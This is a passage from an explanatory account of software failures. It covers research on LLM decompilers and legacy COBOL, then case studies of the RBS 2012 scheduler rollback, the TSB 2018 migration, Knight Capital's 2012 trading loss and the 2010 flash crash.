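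*Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) points out that real COBOL from banks and governments is rarely public, so researchers can't properly measure how well models handle it. To get around this, the paper has AI agents write realistic COBOL programs and then degrade them. That should at least give researchers a known specification to check against, although artificial decay may not closely resemble real decay. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) is closer to practice. Its first author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move 12 features of a company's business software to a modern language, and compared the old and new versions. Twelve features at one company are too few to establish a general success rate.

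If a program's source code is missing, someone has to decompile the program, which means reconstructing source code from the machine instructions. Compilation discards some information. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a whole number and then a decimal. On most current processors, it compiles to the same instructions as one that takes them in the opposite order. Even a perfect decompiler could only guess the order from the function alone, though code elsewhere in the program that calls the function would show it. ExeBench, a widely used benchmark, leaves that code out and so marks some correct answers wrong. When Ashok and colleagues supplied the missing context, the success rate of GPT 6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, rose by up to 26.5% on the affected kinds of function.

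Benchmarks can also overstate a decompiler's accuracy. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) took decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with the standard benchmarks and ran them on a much wider range of inputs. They found that 4.9% of the functions behaved differently from the original, and 13% did for one system. One function divides an image into columns six units wide, with a narrower column at the end. The ten supplied tests never reach the last column. The versions produced by two AI decompilers passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs, while those from two conventional decompilers matched on all 100.

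When a conventional decompiler can't translate part of a program, it leaves a placeholder, and the result often won't compile. Language models tend to replace the placeholder with code that looks plausible. Liu and colleagues used language models to tidy up a conventional decompiler's output for 291 functions from public code libraries. The strongest model raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%. In a separate set of functions with known security flaws, up to a tenth of the decompiled versions no longer produced the crash that reveals the flaw, so an engineer checking that code could wrongly conclude that the original was safe.

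*Decaf* (2026) reports a stricter check alongside ordinary tests, which is whether the recovered code, when recompiled, matches the original machine code byte for byte. If it does, the behaviour is right, but the names and comments may still be wrong because the compiler discards them. A model that decompiled the pension program could label the extra penny a guarantee to early members or a rounding error, and the recompiled code would match either way.

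## RBS, 2012: a failed upgrade and a rollback that made it worse

In June 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group installed a software upgrade that caused problems. Two days later it rolled back the upgrade, returning to the old version. The rollback did far more damage than the upgrade had. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, some of whom could not rely on their accounts for nearly three weeks.

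The group owned RBS itself, NatWest and Ulster Bank, which operated in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. A central department, Technology Services, ran the computers for all three banks.

### What a batch scheduler does

Like the IRS, banks do much of their bookkeeping in overnight batches. A bank divides the night's work among many separate programs, called jobs. One job might bring in payments from other banks, another send out standing orders, and another calculate interest.

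The order of the jobs matters. Suppose a customer has £100 in an account, with a salary of £1,500 due in and a mortgage payment of £600 due out on the same night. The bank makes the mortgage payment if the salary job runs first, but if the mortgage job runs first, the bank may refuse the payment and charge a fee. The interest job has to wait for both.

A batch scheduler is software that manages the jobs that do the bookkeeping. It puts them in queues, starts each one when the jobs before it have finished, and tracks how much of the night's work is done.

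The RBS executive Chris Sullivan told a Northern Ireland Assembly hearing on 5 July 2012 that the systems handled some 250,000 processes and 20 million transactions a night, according to the transcript, *Impact of Ulster Bank Systems Failure on Businesses and Consumers*. Ulster Bank's chief executive, Jim Brown, said the overnight process had run for 25 years without serious failure. The scheduler was a commercial product, CA-7, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland ₤56m for IT failure*. NatWest and Ulster Bank shared one scheduler, and RBS's own accounts had another.

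### From 17 June to 10 July

On Sunday 17 June, Technology Services staff upgraded the scheduler that NatWest and Ulster Bank shared, because the version in use no longer had good enough support. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014), the regulator's formal account of why it fined the banks, the staff moved from version 1 to version 2A, which was version 2 with a patch.

The first full overnight run followed on Monday evening. The mainframe, the large central computer that did the processing, had to work harder than usual. The run slowed and several batches failed. In-house experts restarted them by typing commands, and the whole run finished that night.

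On Tuesday 19 June the team removed the upgrade and restored version 1, which had been in use until that Sunday. A significant number of jobs then failed to appear in its queues, and unprocessed jobs began to pile up. According to BBC News' *Ulster Bank IT problems*, the upgrade had reformatted the jobs' data, and the older software could not read it.

Staff started loading the missing jobs by hand, but they needed to know where the run had stopped, because running a payment job twice could pay people twice and missing one would leave people unpaid. Sullivan told the Assembly that the rollback had wiped the scheduler's record of completed processes, and that nobody yet knew why. Computerworld's *RBS says UK* reports that the group's chief executive, Stephen Hester, wrote to MPs only that staff could not access the record. His letter also contradicted press stories that a junior worker in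 India had caused the failure; the team was in Edinburgh.

By Wednesday morning staff had largely completed NatWest's Tuesday run, more than four hours late, but they had not completed Ulster Bank's, which was over a day behind by Thursday. Ulster Bank's next run began before the previous one had ended, so the queues held jobs from more than one day and the runs interfered with each other. Sullivan said RBS's system rejected any data with the wrong date but Ulster Bank's accepted it, so staff had to sort the two days' data by hand. This took several days. According to Sullivan, the data got mixed because people were trying to bring Ulster Bank up to date quickly.

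Technology Services stabilised the RBS and NatWest runs by the start of 25 June, then concentrated on Ulster Bank, whose scheduler did not fully recover until 10 July. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, Ulster Bank's customers in the Republic got full service back on 16 July. Ulster Bank recovered last because its payments ran after those of the other two banks, an order that dated from the integration of their systems.

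Cash machines and cards mostly kept working, but they relied on out-of-date balances, so a customer whose wages had arrived could still be unable to withdraw cash. As a stopgap, the banks let debit card holders spend up to £200, and Ulster Bank's branches switched to paper and opened on a Sunday. In Ireland, other members of the payments industry helped send payrolls and welfare payments through a different bank.

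Ulster Bank also repeatedly missed the recovery dates it announced. It first expected to restore service by the weekend after the failure, then by the end of the following week. Brown said the dates came from the group's technology staff, who had underestimated the problem. The Central Bank of Ireland found that Ulster Bank, which had relied on its parent for IT under a 2005 agreement, did not properly understand how RBS processed its transactions. Ulster Bank therefore could not judge the dates for itself. This is a clear case of divided knowledge, although the people in Edinburgh evidently lacked some of it too.

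### The rollback that nobody had tested

Before the upgrade, Technology Services had tested a rollback from version 2 to version 1, and the two were compatible. But the group put version 2A into service, and nobody had tested going back from 2A to 1. The patch had made those two versions incompatible. The FCA wrote in its press release that staff removed the upgrade without first testing the consequences, which is fair but leaves out the earlier test of a similar rollback.

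The tests were also flawed because their queues did not contain the volume or types of data that the banks handled on a normal night. Since the trouble on 19 June came from what was in the queues, a test of the right version with unrepresentative data might also have passed. Inadequate testing at full scale also hurt another British bank, TSB, in 2018.

A rollback can combine an old program with new data, a combination that has never run before. The program that ran at RBS on Tuesday was the same one that had run the week before, but version 2A had since changed the data. Programmers cannot usually write a program to handle a format that a later version will introduce. Staff also have less reason to practise a rollback than an upgrade, since they hope never to need it, and when they do need it they are already in trouble. A rollback also made things worse at the American trading firm Knight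 Capital, six weeks after the failure at RBS.

With hindsight, leaving the upgrade in place looks safer, because on Monday night staff had managed to finish the run with version 2A by restarting the failed batches. But they could not have known that this would work again the next night. The FCA did not criticise the decision to roll back, only the lack of testing and control behind it, and it judged the department's response to the failure satisfactory.

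Sullivan assured the Assembly that staff had followed the process for installing and removing upgrades "to the letter". If so, the process allowed them to remove an upgrade without anyone having tried the removal first. The FCA found that the department's change records were not always complete or accurate, and that a second team, meant to challenge the department's view of risk, had very limited IT skills. That team did not object when nobody carried out a risk assessment for the upgrade.

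The group's internal auditors finished an audit of the overnight batches in August 2010, almost two years before the incident. Their planning documents had correctly identified the risk of a batch failure, and the audit covered the procedures for rolling back changes to this scheduler. The auditors could not fully test the controls because nobody had documented the steps taken in earlier changes and rollbacks. They recorded this gap in their working papers but left it out of the final report, reasoning that the change management system showed evidence of controls and that other safeguards existed. The FCA could not establish whether they ever told Technology Services about the gap.

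RBS could have checked most of what it did not know. Someone could have found out before 17 June what a rollback from 2A would do, and the auditors had noticed that evidence about earlier rollbacks was missing. The long record of success probably made people less curious. In July 2012 the board's minutes recorded that "with hindsight, batch processing was taken for granted". The group's written policy on IT continuity concentrated on the loss of an entire data centre, which is much rarer than a software failure. RBS was probably not unusual in this focus, since an outside expert had reviewed an earlier version of the policy in 2011 and found it adequate and comparable with those of similar banks.

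### Why RBS's own customers suffered less

The FCA recorded how many days passed before each service was fully working again:

| Service | RBS | NatWest | Ulster Bank, Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch counters | unaffected | 9 | 20 |
| Online banking | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Cash machines | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Debit card authorisation | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| International trade and UK bonds | 29 | 29 | 29 |

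RBS's accounts had their own scheduler, which Technology Services had not upgraded that weekend. RBS's services were still disrupted, because it could not complete its own updates without accurate and timely information from the other two banks, including the payments their customers were making to RBS customers. The whole group used one system for international trade and bonds, and all three banks waited equally long.

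The separate scheduler explains only part of the pattern. NatWest shared the failed scheduler with Ulster Bank, yet its cash machines recovered a day after RBS's and ten days before Ulster Bank's. The difference between NatWest and Ulster Bank came from the order of the runs and the mixing of dates. (The number of days is also a crude measure, since it doesn't show how badly a service was working on each of them.)

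Having separate schedulers protected RBS only because the team upgraded one and left the other alone. If the team had upgraded and rolled back both on the same days, both could have failed in the same way, a common-mode failure like the one that stopped NATS's main and backup systems together.

### What it cost and what the group changed

The failure may have affected 635 of the group's systems, including 75 that handled payments, and the banks had to correct 7 million accounts. They paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms in the UK who banked elsewhere. Ulster Bank paid about €59 million more in the Republic of Ireland. The Herald puts the cost of compensation and extra staff pay at £175 million.

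The FCA fined the banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2014), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined them £14 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling early. The Central Bank of Ireland fined Ulster Bank €3.5 million.

The group spent much more on its systems than on fines. RBS (2014) announced an extra £750 million over three years to make its IT safer and more resilient, although this covered much more than overnight processing. By October 2012, the group had strengthened its tests for upgrades and added earlier warnings of delays in the nightly run, according to testimony in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Ulster Bank* (2012). Since March 2014, RBS, NatWest and the two halves of Ulster Bank have each had their own scheduler, which the group says runs twice as fast as before. The group also set up a "mirror bank", a copy of the systems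 and data for important services, so that it can process transactions while it repairs the originals.

RBS (2014) also told customers that it had mapped in detail the people, buildings and technology that its most important services depended on. This suggests that it had no adequate map before.

### Were the old systems to blame?

The FCA concluded that the failure resulted from poor management of IT risk, including testing, rather than from too little investment in IT. It noted that the group spent over £1 billion a year maintaining its infrastructure, that its software was up to date and that its mainframe technology was under five years old.

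The point about the mainframe is weaker than it looks, because the FCA may have been describing the replacement. It was writing in the present tense in November 2014, and The Register's *RBS Mainframe Meltdown* (2013) had already reported that RBS was spending £450 million on a replacement for the failed mainframe and on new backup.

Other people blamed the systems' age and the way the group had joined them together. Within two weeks of the failure, The Economist's *Really Bad Systems* (2012) reported that Britain's big banks had grown through acquisitions and often cobbled their computer systems together. Many of these systems dated from the 1970s, and probably nobody had written down many details of how they worked. An unnamed regulator said RBS had the problem "in spades". A former RBS employee told The Register that a diagram of the data flows between the bank's major systems filled a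 projection screen, and that the screen went black when someone added the minor systems.

Some of this testimony comes from interested parties. Lev Lesokhin, who in Computer Weekly called legacy infrastructure the underlying issue, worked for Cast, a company that tests and analyses software. So did the expert whom The Economist quoted on the 1970s systems.

The bank's own chief executive, Ross McEwan, seemed to agree with the critics when he said in a statement from RBS (2013), "For decades, RBS failed to invest properly in its systems." But he was apologising for a different outage, in December 2013, and had been in the job only since October, so he had little reason to defend his predecessors' spending. A year later RBS accepted the FCA's findings in full. McEwan's statement is compatible with those findings if he meant that the bank spent plenty of money on the wrong things.

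The FCA has the better explanation of how the failure began. Two versions of a commercial product, one of them brand new, were incompatible, and a realistic test would probably have exposed the problem. A bank could have made the same mistake without having any code from the 1970s.

The systems' entanglement explains more than their age does about why the failure spread and lasted. Ulster Bank's customers waited longest because of the order of the three banks' runs and the way their systems treated dates. The FCA said that Technology Services could have limited the damage by giving each scheduler fewer jobs, reducing the links between the schedulers, and separating NatWest from Ulster Bank. All three are design changes that don't depend on the systems' age.

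Replacing everything might not have solved the problem for long. Another former employee told The Register that rewriting the systems as large single programs would be painful and expensive. This person thought the bank would eventually become reluctant to change the central program and start attaching smaller systems to it again.

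## TSB, 2018: moving a whole bank to a platform untested at scale

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about 5 million customers from computers run by Lloyds Banking Group to a new platform, and many customers then could not use their accounts. TSB had no old version to go back to, unlike RBS, a larger bank that went back to one after a failed upgrade in 2012 and made matters worse. The TSB platform was too new to be a legacy system. Its builders had started work only two years earlier and were still working on it, but TSB did not have a full set of designs for what they had built.

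### Why TSB left a platform that worked

TSB belonged to Lloyds until 2014 and rented its IT platform from Lloyds after the split, under a contract that could run until 2024. In its 2022 notice fining TSB, the PRA described that platform as stable, resilient and able to grow. TSB still had reasons to leave: the contract would eventually end, TSB wanted lower costs and more freedom to make changes, and the regulator made it hold extra capital because it depended on another big bank.

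The contract allowed TSB either to have another company run a copy of the Lloyds platform or to move to a different one. Outside advisers recommended the copy in December 2014, and TSB's board confirmed that choice in June 2015. A month later Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto its own platform, Proteo, and estimated in its offer that moving TSB would save about £160 million a year. By December 2015 the board preferred Proteo, which the advisers had never considered, but it kept its right to the copy for the time being.

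TSB could not use the Spanish version of Proteo unchanged, because British products and rules differ. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, Sabis, had to build a new version, Proteo4UK, in new data centres. Only 69 of Proteo4UK's 221 applications already existed in Proteo. In earlier migrations, Sabadell had either moved data onto a platform that was already running or created a platform with few changes to its functions. This time it had to build the platform, adapt it and move the data onto it in about two years.

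### One weekend and no way back

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, then moved most of the rest, including customers' accounts, in a single weekend. Moving in stages would have cost more, and TSB believed Lloyds would resist it. Stages would also have split customers' accounts between two platforms, so a customer might not have been able to see a mortgage and a current account in the same place. But the single move left no time to run the old and new systems side by side on everybody's accounts, which is the safer way to replace a system.

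The move was irreversible for two reasons. TSB first had to give Lloyds formal notice, ending TSB's right to the copy, and it planned to do this on 12 April, ten days before the new platform opened. Once the data had moved, TSB would also have only a very short time to stop Lloyds's platform from being shut down. The board had seen the danger in December 2015, when it recorded in its minutes that TSB must not give up the copy and then find itself "without an IT infrastructure".

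IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, contrasted TSB's migration with one it had worked on at another financial firm. According to Computer Weekly, that firm ran several trial migrations, undid them and fixed the faults, then opened the new platform to project members, staff and chosen groups of customers in turn. IBM was describing its own work, so it naturally chose a success. TSB did hold rehearsals, and about 2,000 of its staff tried the platform as customers, but a group that small could not show how the platform would perform with millions of users.

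### A date first, then a plan

Sabadell wanted the move finished by the end of 2017, so TSB's planners started from a date, 5 November 2017, and fitted the design, building and testing in before it. Project managers call this planning "right to left". Planning left to right means listing the work, estimating how long each piece will take and working out the end date from those estimates. The planners told the board that their plan was "aspirational" and needed checking by planning left to right. When they presented the full plan in March 2016, TSB was already three months late in working out what the platform had to do.

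In September 2017 TSB accepted that it would miss the November date. A report to the board now described that date as a "forcing mechanism" based on "very little information". Nine days later TSB announced that it was replanning the move for the first quarter of 2018. The board did not approve a new plan until almost a month after the announcement.

In acceptance tests, the bank's staff check that each function does what they need. Judging by the previous five months, consultants had just estimated that the full set of remaining tests would take until May 2018, and a reduced set of 38,848 until the end of February. Under the new plan, testing would start later and include 39,278 tests, yet nearly all of them would be finished by the end of December. Its assumptions included that the tests would reveal no new business defects. Testing actually continued into April, and TSB finished it only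 by postponing some functions until after the move.

The new plan also contained 15 principles, several of them meant to reduce risk, and TSB departed from three. One was to do less work in parallel, because a change made during one kind of test can invalidate the results of another. Another was to complete a clean trial transfer of the data before starting full rehearsals. The third was to set aside time at the end to repeat earlier tests, in case later changes had broken something. TSB ran out of time to do this as a separate stage, though it repeated some of them during other tests.

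The PRA warned in July 2017 that the delays might tempt TSB to cut corners. The PRA accepts that TSB always meant to wait until it was ready. But TSB had to decide what would count as ready, and it did so with very little time left.

### Why TSB tested only one data centre

Proteo4UK ran in two data centres. TSB chose an active-active arrangement, in which both centres serve customers at once and each has enough capacity to carry the whole load alone. A global load balancer sends each request from a phone or browser to one centre or the other. In the alternative, active-passive, one centre serves all the customers and the other stands by to take over if the first fails.

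Suppose a customer logs in and the balancer sends her request to centre A. A security program there checks her password and opens a session, a temporary record that she has logged in. When she then makes a payment, the balancer has to send that request to centre A too, because centre B doesn't have her session.

TSB planned to test internet and mobile banking under a heavy load with both centres running. Its contract with Sabis had envisaged a separate copy of the platform for such tests, but none was available, so TSB had to test on the live equipment. This would have put the cash machines out of action for three or four hours. The committee in charge of testing discussed the problem on 28 February 2018, and TSB initially decided to test both centres anyway. Sabis then proposed testing one centre and leaving the live services on the other. TSB's IT department agreed informally, without recording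 the decision or referring it to any committee, because it considered the matter purely technical and free of risk.

The department reasoned that if one centre could cope with all the customers, two would cope easily. That is a fair argument about capacity, but it assumes that the centres are set up identically and don't interfere with each other. TSB had assurances about the set-up and did not check the settings itself, because checking would have been expensive and unlikely to find one wrong line.

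Both the load balancer and the security program were wrongly configured. The balancer's rules corrupted its own configuration after it began to spread services across the two centres, a fault that is hard to trigger by testing only one centre. TSB had built the second centre to keep the bank running in an emergency, but the arrangement for sharing work with it helped to cause the failure. The fault is a good example of what Perrow calls interactive complexity, because it arose from the connection between parts that might each have passed a test alone.

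The FCA thinks the full test would probably have caught this. The PRA concludes only that TSB lost a chance to find some of the faults. Load tests measure whether a system responds quickly enough and are not designed to check settings, which supports the PRA's more cautious view. Still, large numbers of failing sessions would have been hard to overlook.

### What broke

According to TSB (2019), the data for every account moved across accurate "to the penny". But soon after online banking opened on Sunday evening, about 40 customers reported that they could see other people's finances, usually those of relatives. TSB shut the service at 7pm to investigate, and later found that this had happened to 440 customers.

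TSB reopened internet banking and the app at 2am on Monday. Customers tried to log in about 900,000 times that day. Only about 10% of attempts succeeded on internet banking, while the app's success rate rose from about 65% to 80%. Of the payments customers then attempted, 59% failed on internet banking and 48% on the app. The load balancer was sending some requests to the wrong data centre, so customers saw messages such as "your session has expired". Other faults also caused problems, including a part of the platform that used enormous amounts of memory.

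Customers who could not get online phoned instead. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but another configuration error left it with only about a quarter of the intended phone lines. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to branches, where the counter software was crashing and staff could not read debit cards or print withdrawal slips. Online, phone and branch services all depended on the new platform, so they failed together, and customers could not switch from one to another as they normally would.

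Online banking improved markedly on Thursday 26 April, but some faults lasted into June, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. In March, the bank's executives had rehearsed a crisis that included failures online and on the phones. They assumed the faults would be fixed within a few days, but Sabis, which would have to fix them, did not take part in the exercise.

### How paperwork took the place of understanding

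When TSB's board approved the move, it had a 972-page readiness memo, and consultants had produced more than 40 reports during the project. Each department had answered a grid of questions about its readiness, stored the evidence in an online archive and signed a statement that it was ready. The statements were identical, except that the IT department's had an extra paragraph about Sabis.

The board relied on the memo for the claim that the platform could cope with all of TSB's customers, and the memo relied on the signed statements. Since February, the other departments had relied on the IT department to tell them which load tests it had done. The IT department sent them a two-page summary of the results at 5.19pm on 17 April, the day before the board met. The full 65-page report mentioned that the load tests had used only one centre, but presented this as a reason to expect even better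 performance in live use. Neither document mentioned any risk in testing only one centre.

The evidence that Sabis was ready was no firmer. Four critical suppliers wrote to Sabis about their readiness, Sabis wrote to TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, and Abarca wrote one paragraph for the board. Most of the suppliers listed work still to do, and to some extent they described what they expected rather than what they had done. On 5 April Sabis wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. According to the PRA's notice about Abarca, he told the board that Sabis "will be ready" and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board's papers did not include Sabis's letter, so the directors could not see how tentative it was.

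By December 2016, TSB had also completed a list of 22 risks to the project. A committee reviewed the list every month but never changed it. No item explicitly covered the risk that Sabis would fail to do its job. Two weeks before the move, executives asked the risk oversight team to finish its work, partly to avoid new tasks that nobody would have time to complete.

After the failure, IBM wrote that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for deciding whether the platform was ready, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. TSB replied that these were very early hypotheses, formed after only three days. That objection is reasonable, but the regulators reached similar conclusions about the evidence after much longer investigations. The signatures recorded who had accepted responsibility for each part of the bank, but the people signing did not know how the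 two data centres would behave together.

### A new system in 85 pieces

Sabis relied on 85 other companies to supply and run parts of the platform. TSB had a contract with Sabis but not with these companies, and Sabis had never managed a large number of British subcontractors. TSB did not look closely at Sabis's experience. It did not assess Sabis as it would have an outside supplier, because both belonged to Sabadell, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*.

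The contract required Sabis to provide design documents, which would have shown what it meant to build and why. In 2017 TSB agreed to accept a database of what Sabis had actually built. Such a database is useful for repairs, but it records wrong settings as well as right ones, so someone has to compare it with the design to find a mistake. By February 2018 TSB had neither a complete database nor a full set of designs, but its internal auditors closed the matter. A member of the IT department emailed a colleague, "I'll stay quiet with audit", and added that they must keep pressing for the information.

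So a system can be opaque from its first day. The IRS had to recover rules that programmers had written into the Master File decades earlier, but TSB's suppliers were still around, and each presumably understood its own part. Nobody had put that knowledge together. Engineers also could have compared the settings in the two centres before April, but they did not. In Naur's terms, probably no team ever had a theory of the whole platform.

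### The cost, and the argument over blame

The failure affected 1.9 million customers. TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress, most commonly £150 to a customer. In December 2022 the FCA fined it £29.75 million and the PRA £18.9 million. The total of £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled, according to the Bank of England. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to obtain enough assurance from Sabis, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

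TSB had meanwhile commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019), which found that neither the platform nor Sabis was ready and that TSB had gone live with a system "neither stable nor complete" (quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*). According to Tech Monitor, the bank had lowered its targets after internet banking failed to handle the original test load. Slaughter and May criticised the board for not asking the executives some common-sense questions. According to Williams (2019), it also found that Abarca had made an "ill-judged" assessment of the bank's readiness and had failed to alert management to problems.

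TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, apologised to customers but said the report did not "paint the full picture". The bank argued that it had specified two identical data centres and that their inconsistent configuration was a key cause of the disruption. It said the board had acted on extensive evidence, including successful rehearsals, assurances from suppliers and the pilot with staff. The board seems to have believed this evidence. But the specification didn't ensure that the centres were identical, and TSB had neither tested them together under load nor obtained the documents it needed to compare them properly.

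According to *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown*, Paul Pester, the chief executive who left a few months after the failure, called the report "scattergun" and accused Sabadell and Sabis of cutting corners on tests. In Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), he says that if the findings were right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" by testing only one centre, and the decision had been kept from him and the board. The PRA's findings partly support him, since nobody referred the decision upwards. But Pester's own IT department had agreed to Sabis's proposal.

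TSB has since taken direct control of its IT operations. This should help it see how the parts of its platform fit together, although it still has to buy many of them from other companies.

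## Trading software: Knight Capital in 2012 and the flash crash of 2010

The failures at RBS and TSB lasted for weeks, which gave staff time to try several repairs. Trading software allows far less time. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a Jersey City broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on orders that its computers sent in 45 minutes. That failure began with old code at a single firm. On 6 May 2010, the programs of many firms together drove US share prices down and back up within about half an hour, apparently without any software breaking down.

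### The chain of causes at Knight

The fullest account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight sent many of its orders to market through a program called a router, which divided each "parent" order it received from Knight's other systems into "child" orders for different exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares for a customer, for example, the router might try to buy 400 on one exchange and 300 on each of two others. In an old function of the router called Power Peg, a counter added up the shares bought so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled.

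Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers. This unused code, which programmers call dead code, could still run if an order arrived with a particular flag, a yes-or-no setting, switched to "yes". In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another purpose, and nobody retested Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could start but could not stop. The defect did no harm for seven years because no order triggered the code.

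In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August. Knight wrote code to take part and reused Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on. Reusing the flag was safe only if the old code had been removed from every server. Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, which is normally a sensible precaution. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

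The loss probably would not have happened if any of these steps had been missing. For instance, if Knight had not moved the counter, the eighth server would still have run an obsolete function, but it would have stopped once each order was filled.

### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9.30am, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customers who already had all their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to the router.

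Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, and the router turned them into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 trades a second, at roughly 100 shares each. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost about 7% of their combined value, or about $10 million for every minute the fault had lasted. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

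Knight had received a warning. From about 8.01am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so anyone who remembered it might have wondered why it was producing errors. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

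Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the ones building up the position were coming from.

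Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. They reasonably suspected the newest code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback had spread the damage, as one had at RBS six weeks earlier. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even if nobody knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

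### The checks that Knight lacked

The SEC thought simple measures could have prevented the episode. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped. Knight could also have included the emails in its monitoring.

Somebody would have had to remember that Power Peg existed to order that retest. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking two controls that didn't depend on anyone remembering it. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, so that a request for 1,000 shares could not turn into purchases of 2 million. The other would have automatically blocked new orders once the firm had too much money at risk.

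*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), a post on a finance blog, disputes this part of the case. It ranks the missing retest as the worst mistake and the missed server as perhaps the least serious. It argues that the SEC padded its case with other failings because the rule Knight broke dates only from 2010, after the two earliest mistakes. On this view, code that only other code calls doesn't normally need its own controls, just as a program need not ask for a password again at every step. The comparison doesn't fit the router very well, because the router itself created the excess orders. Checks further upstream could examine only the 212 parent orders, which had nothing wrong with them.

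Knight had an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 it used made-up data for a weekend disaster drill, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still quoting prices based on that data, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems might also send bad orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly", with changes that would prevent only an exact repeat. Knight's formal review of its controls had a similar weakness. Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

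Knight's settlement with the SEC included a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with the loss. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

Knight may have forgotten some of what it needed to know, but it had not checked most of it. The code was on Knight's own servers, and a test could have exposed the fault at any time after 2005. In the flash crash, a firm could have understood every line of its own software and still not have known what would happen.

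### How one sale became a crash

Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account of the flash crash in September 2010 as the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the same trades by the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings.

At 2.32pm a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund wanted protection against a fall in the shares it held. Prices were already unusually volatile. The fund used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

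High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They then sold them, often to each other. In an early version of their study, the economists (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) called this a "hot potato" effect. Each resale added to the trading volume, which the fund's program used to set how much it sold. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders pass those and other contracts around until that second minute's volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800 in the third, even though nobody new wants to own them.

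Other firms spread the fall to the stock market. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it represents, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from such gaps) bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds. By 28 seconds past 2.45pm, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of that morning's number.

The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, but some individual shares kept falling because so few buyers remained. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2.49pm and at $39.51 by 2.50pm, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Such extreme prices came from "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that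 dealers don't expect anyone to accept.

The 2010 flash crash was an example of tight coupling between firms. The fund's program responded to volume within a minute and the fast traders responded to prices within seconds, so people had little time to step in.

### Did the fast traders behave unusually?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, with the account on each side. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. For each group they estimated, in slightly simplified form:

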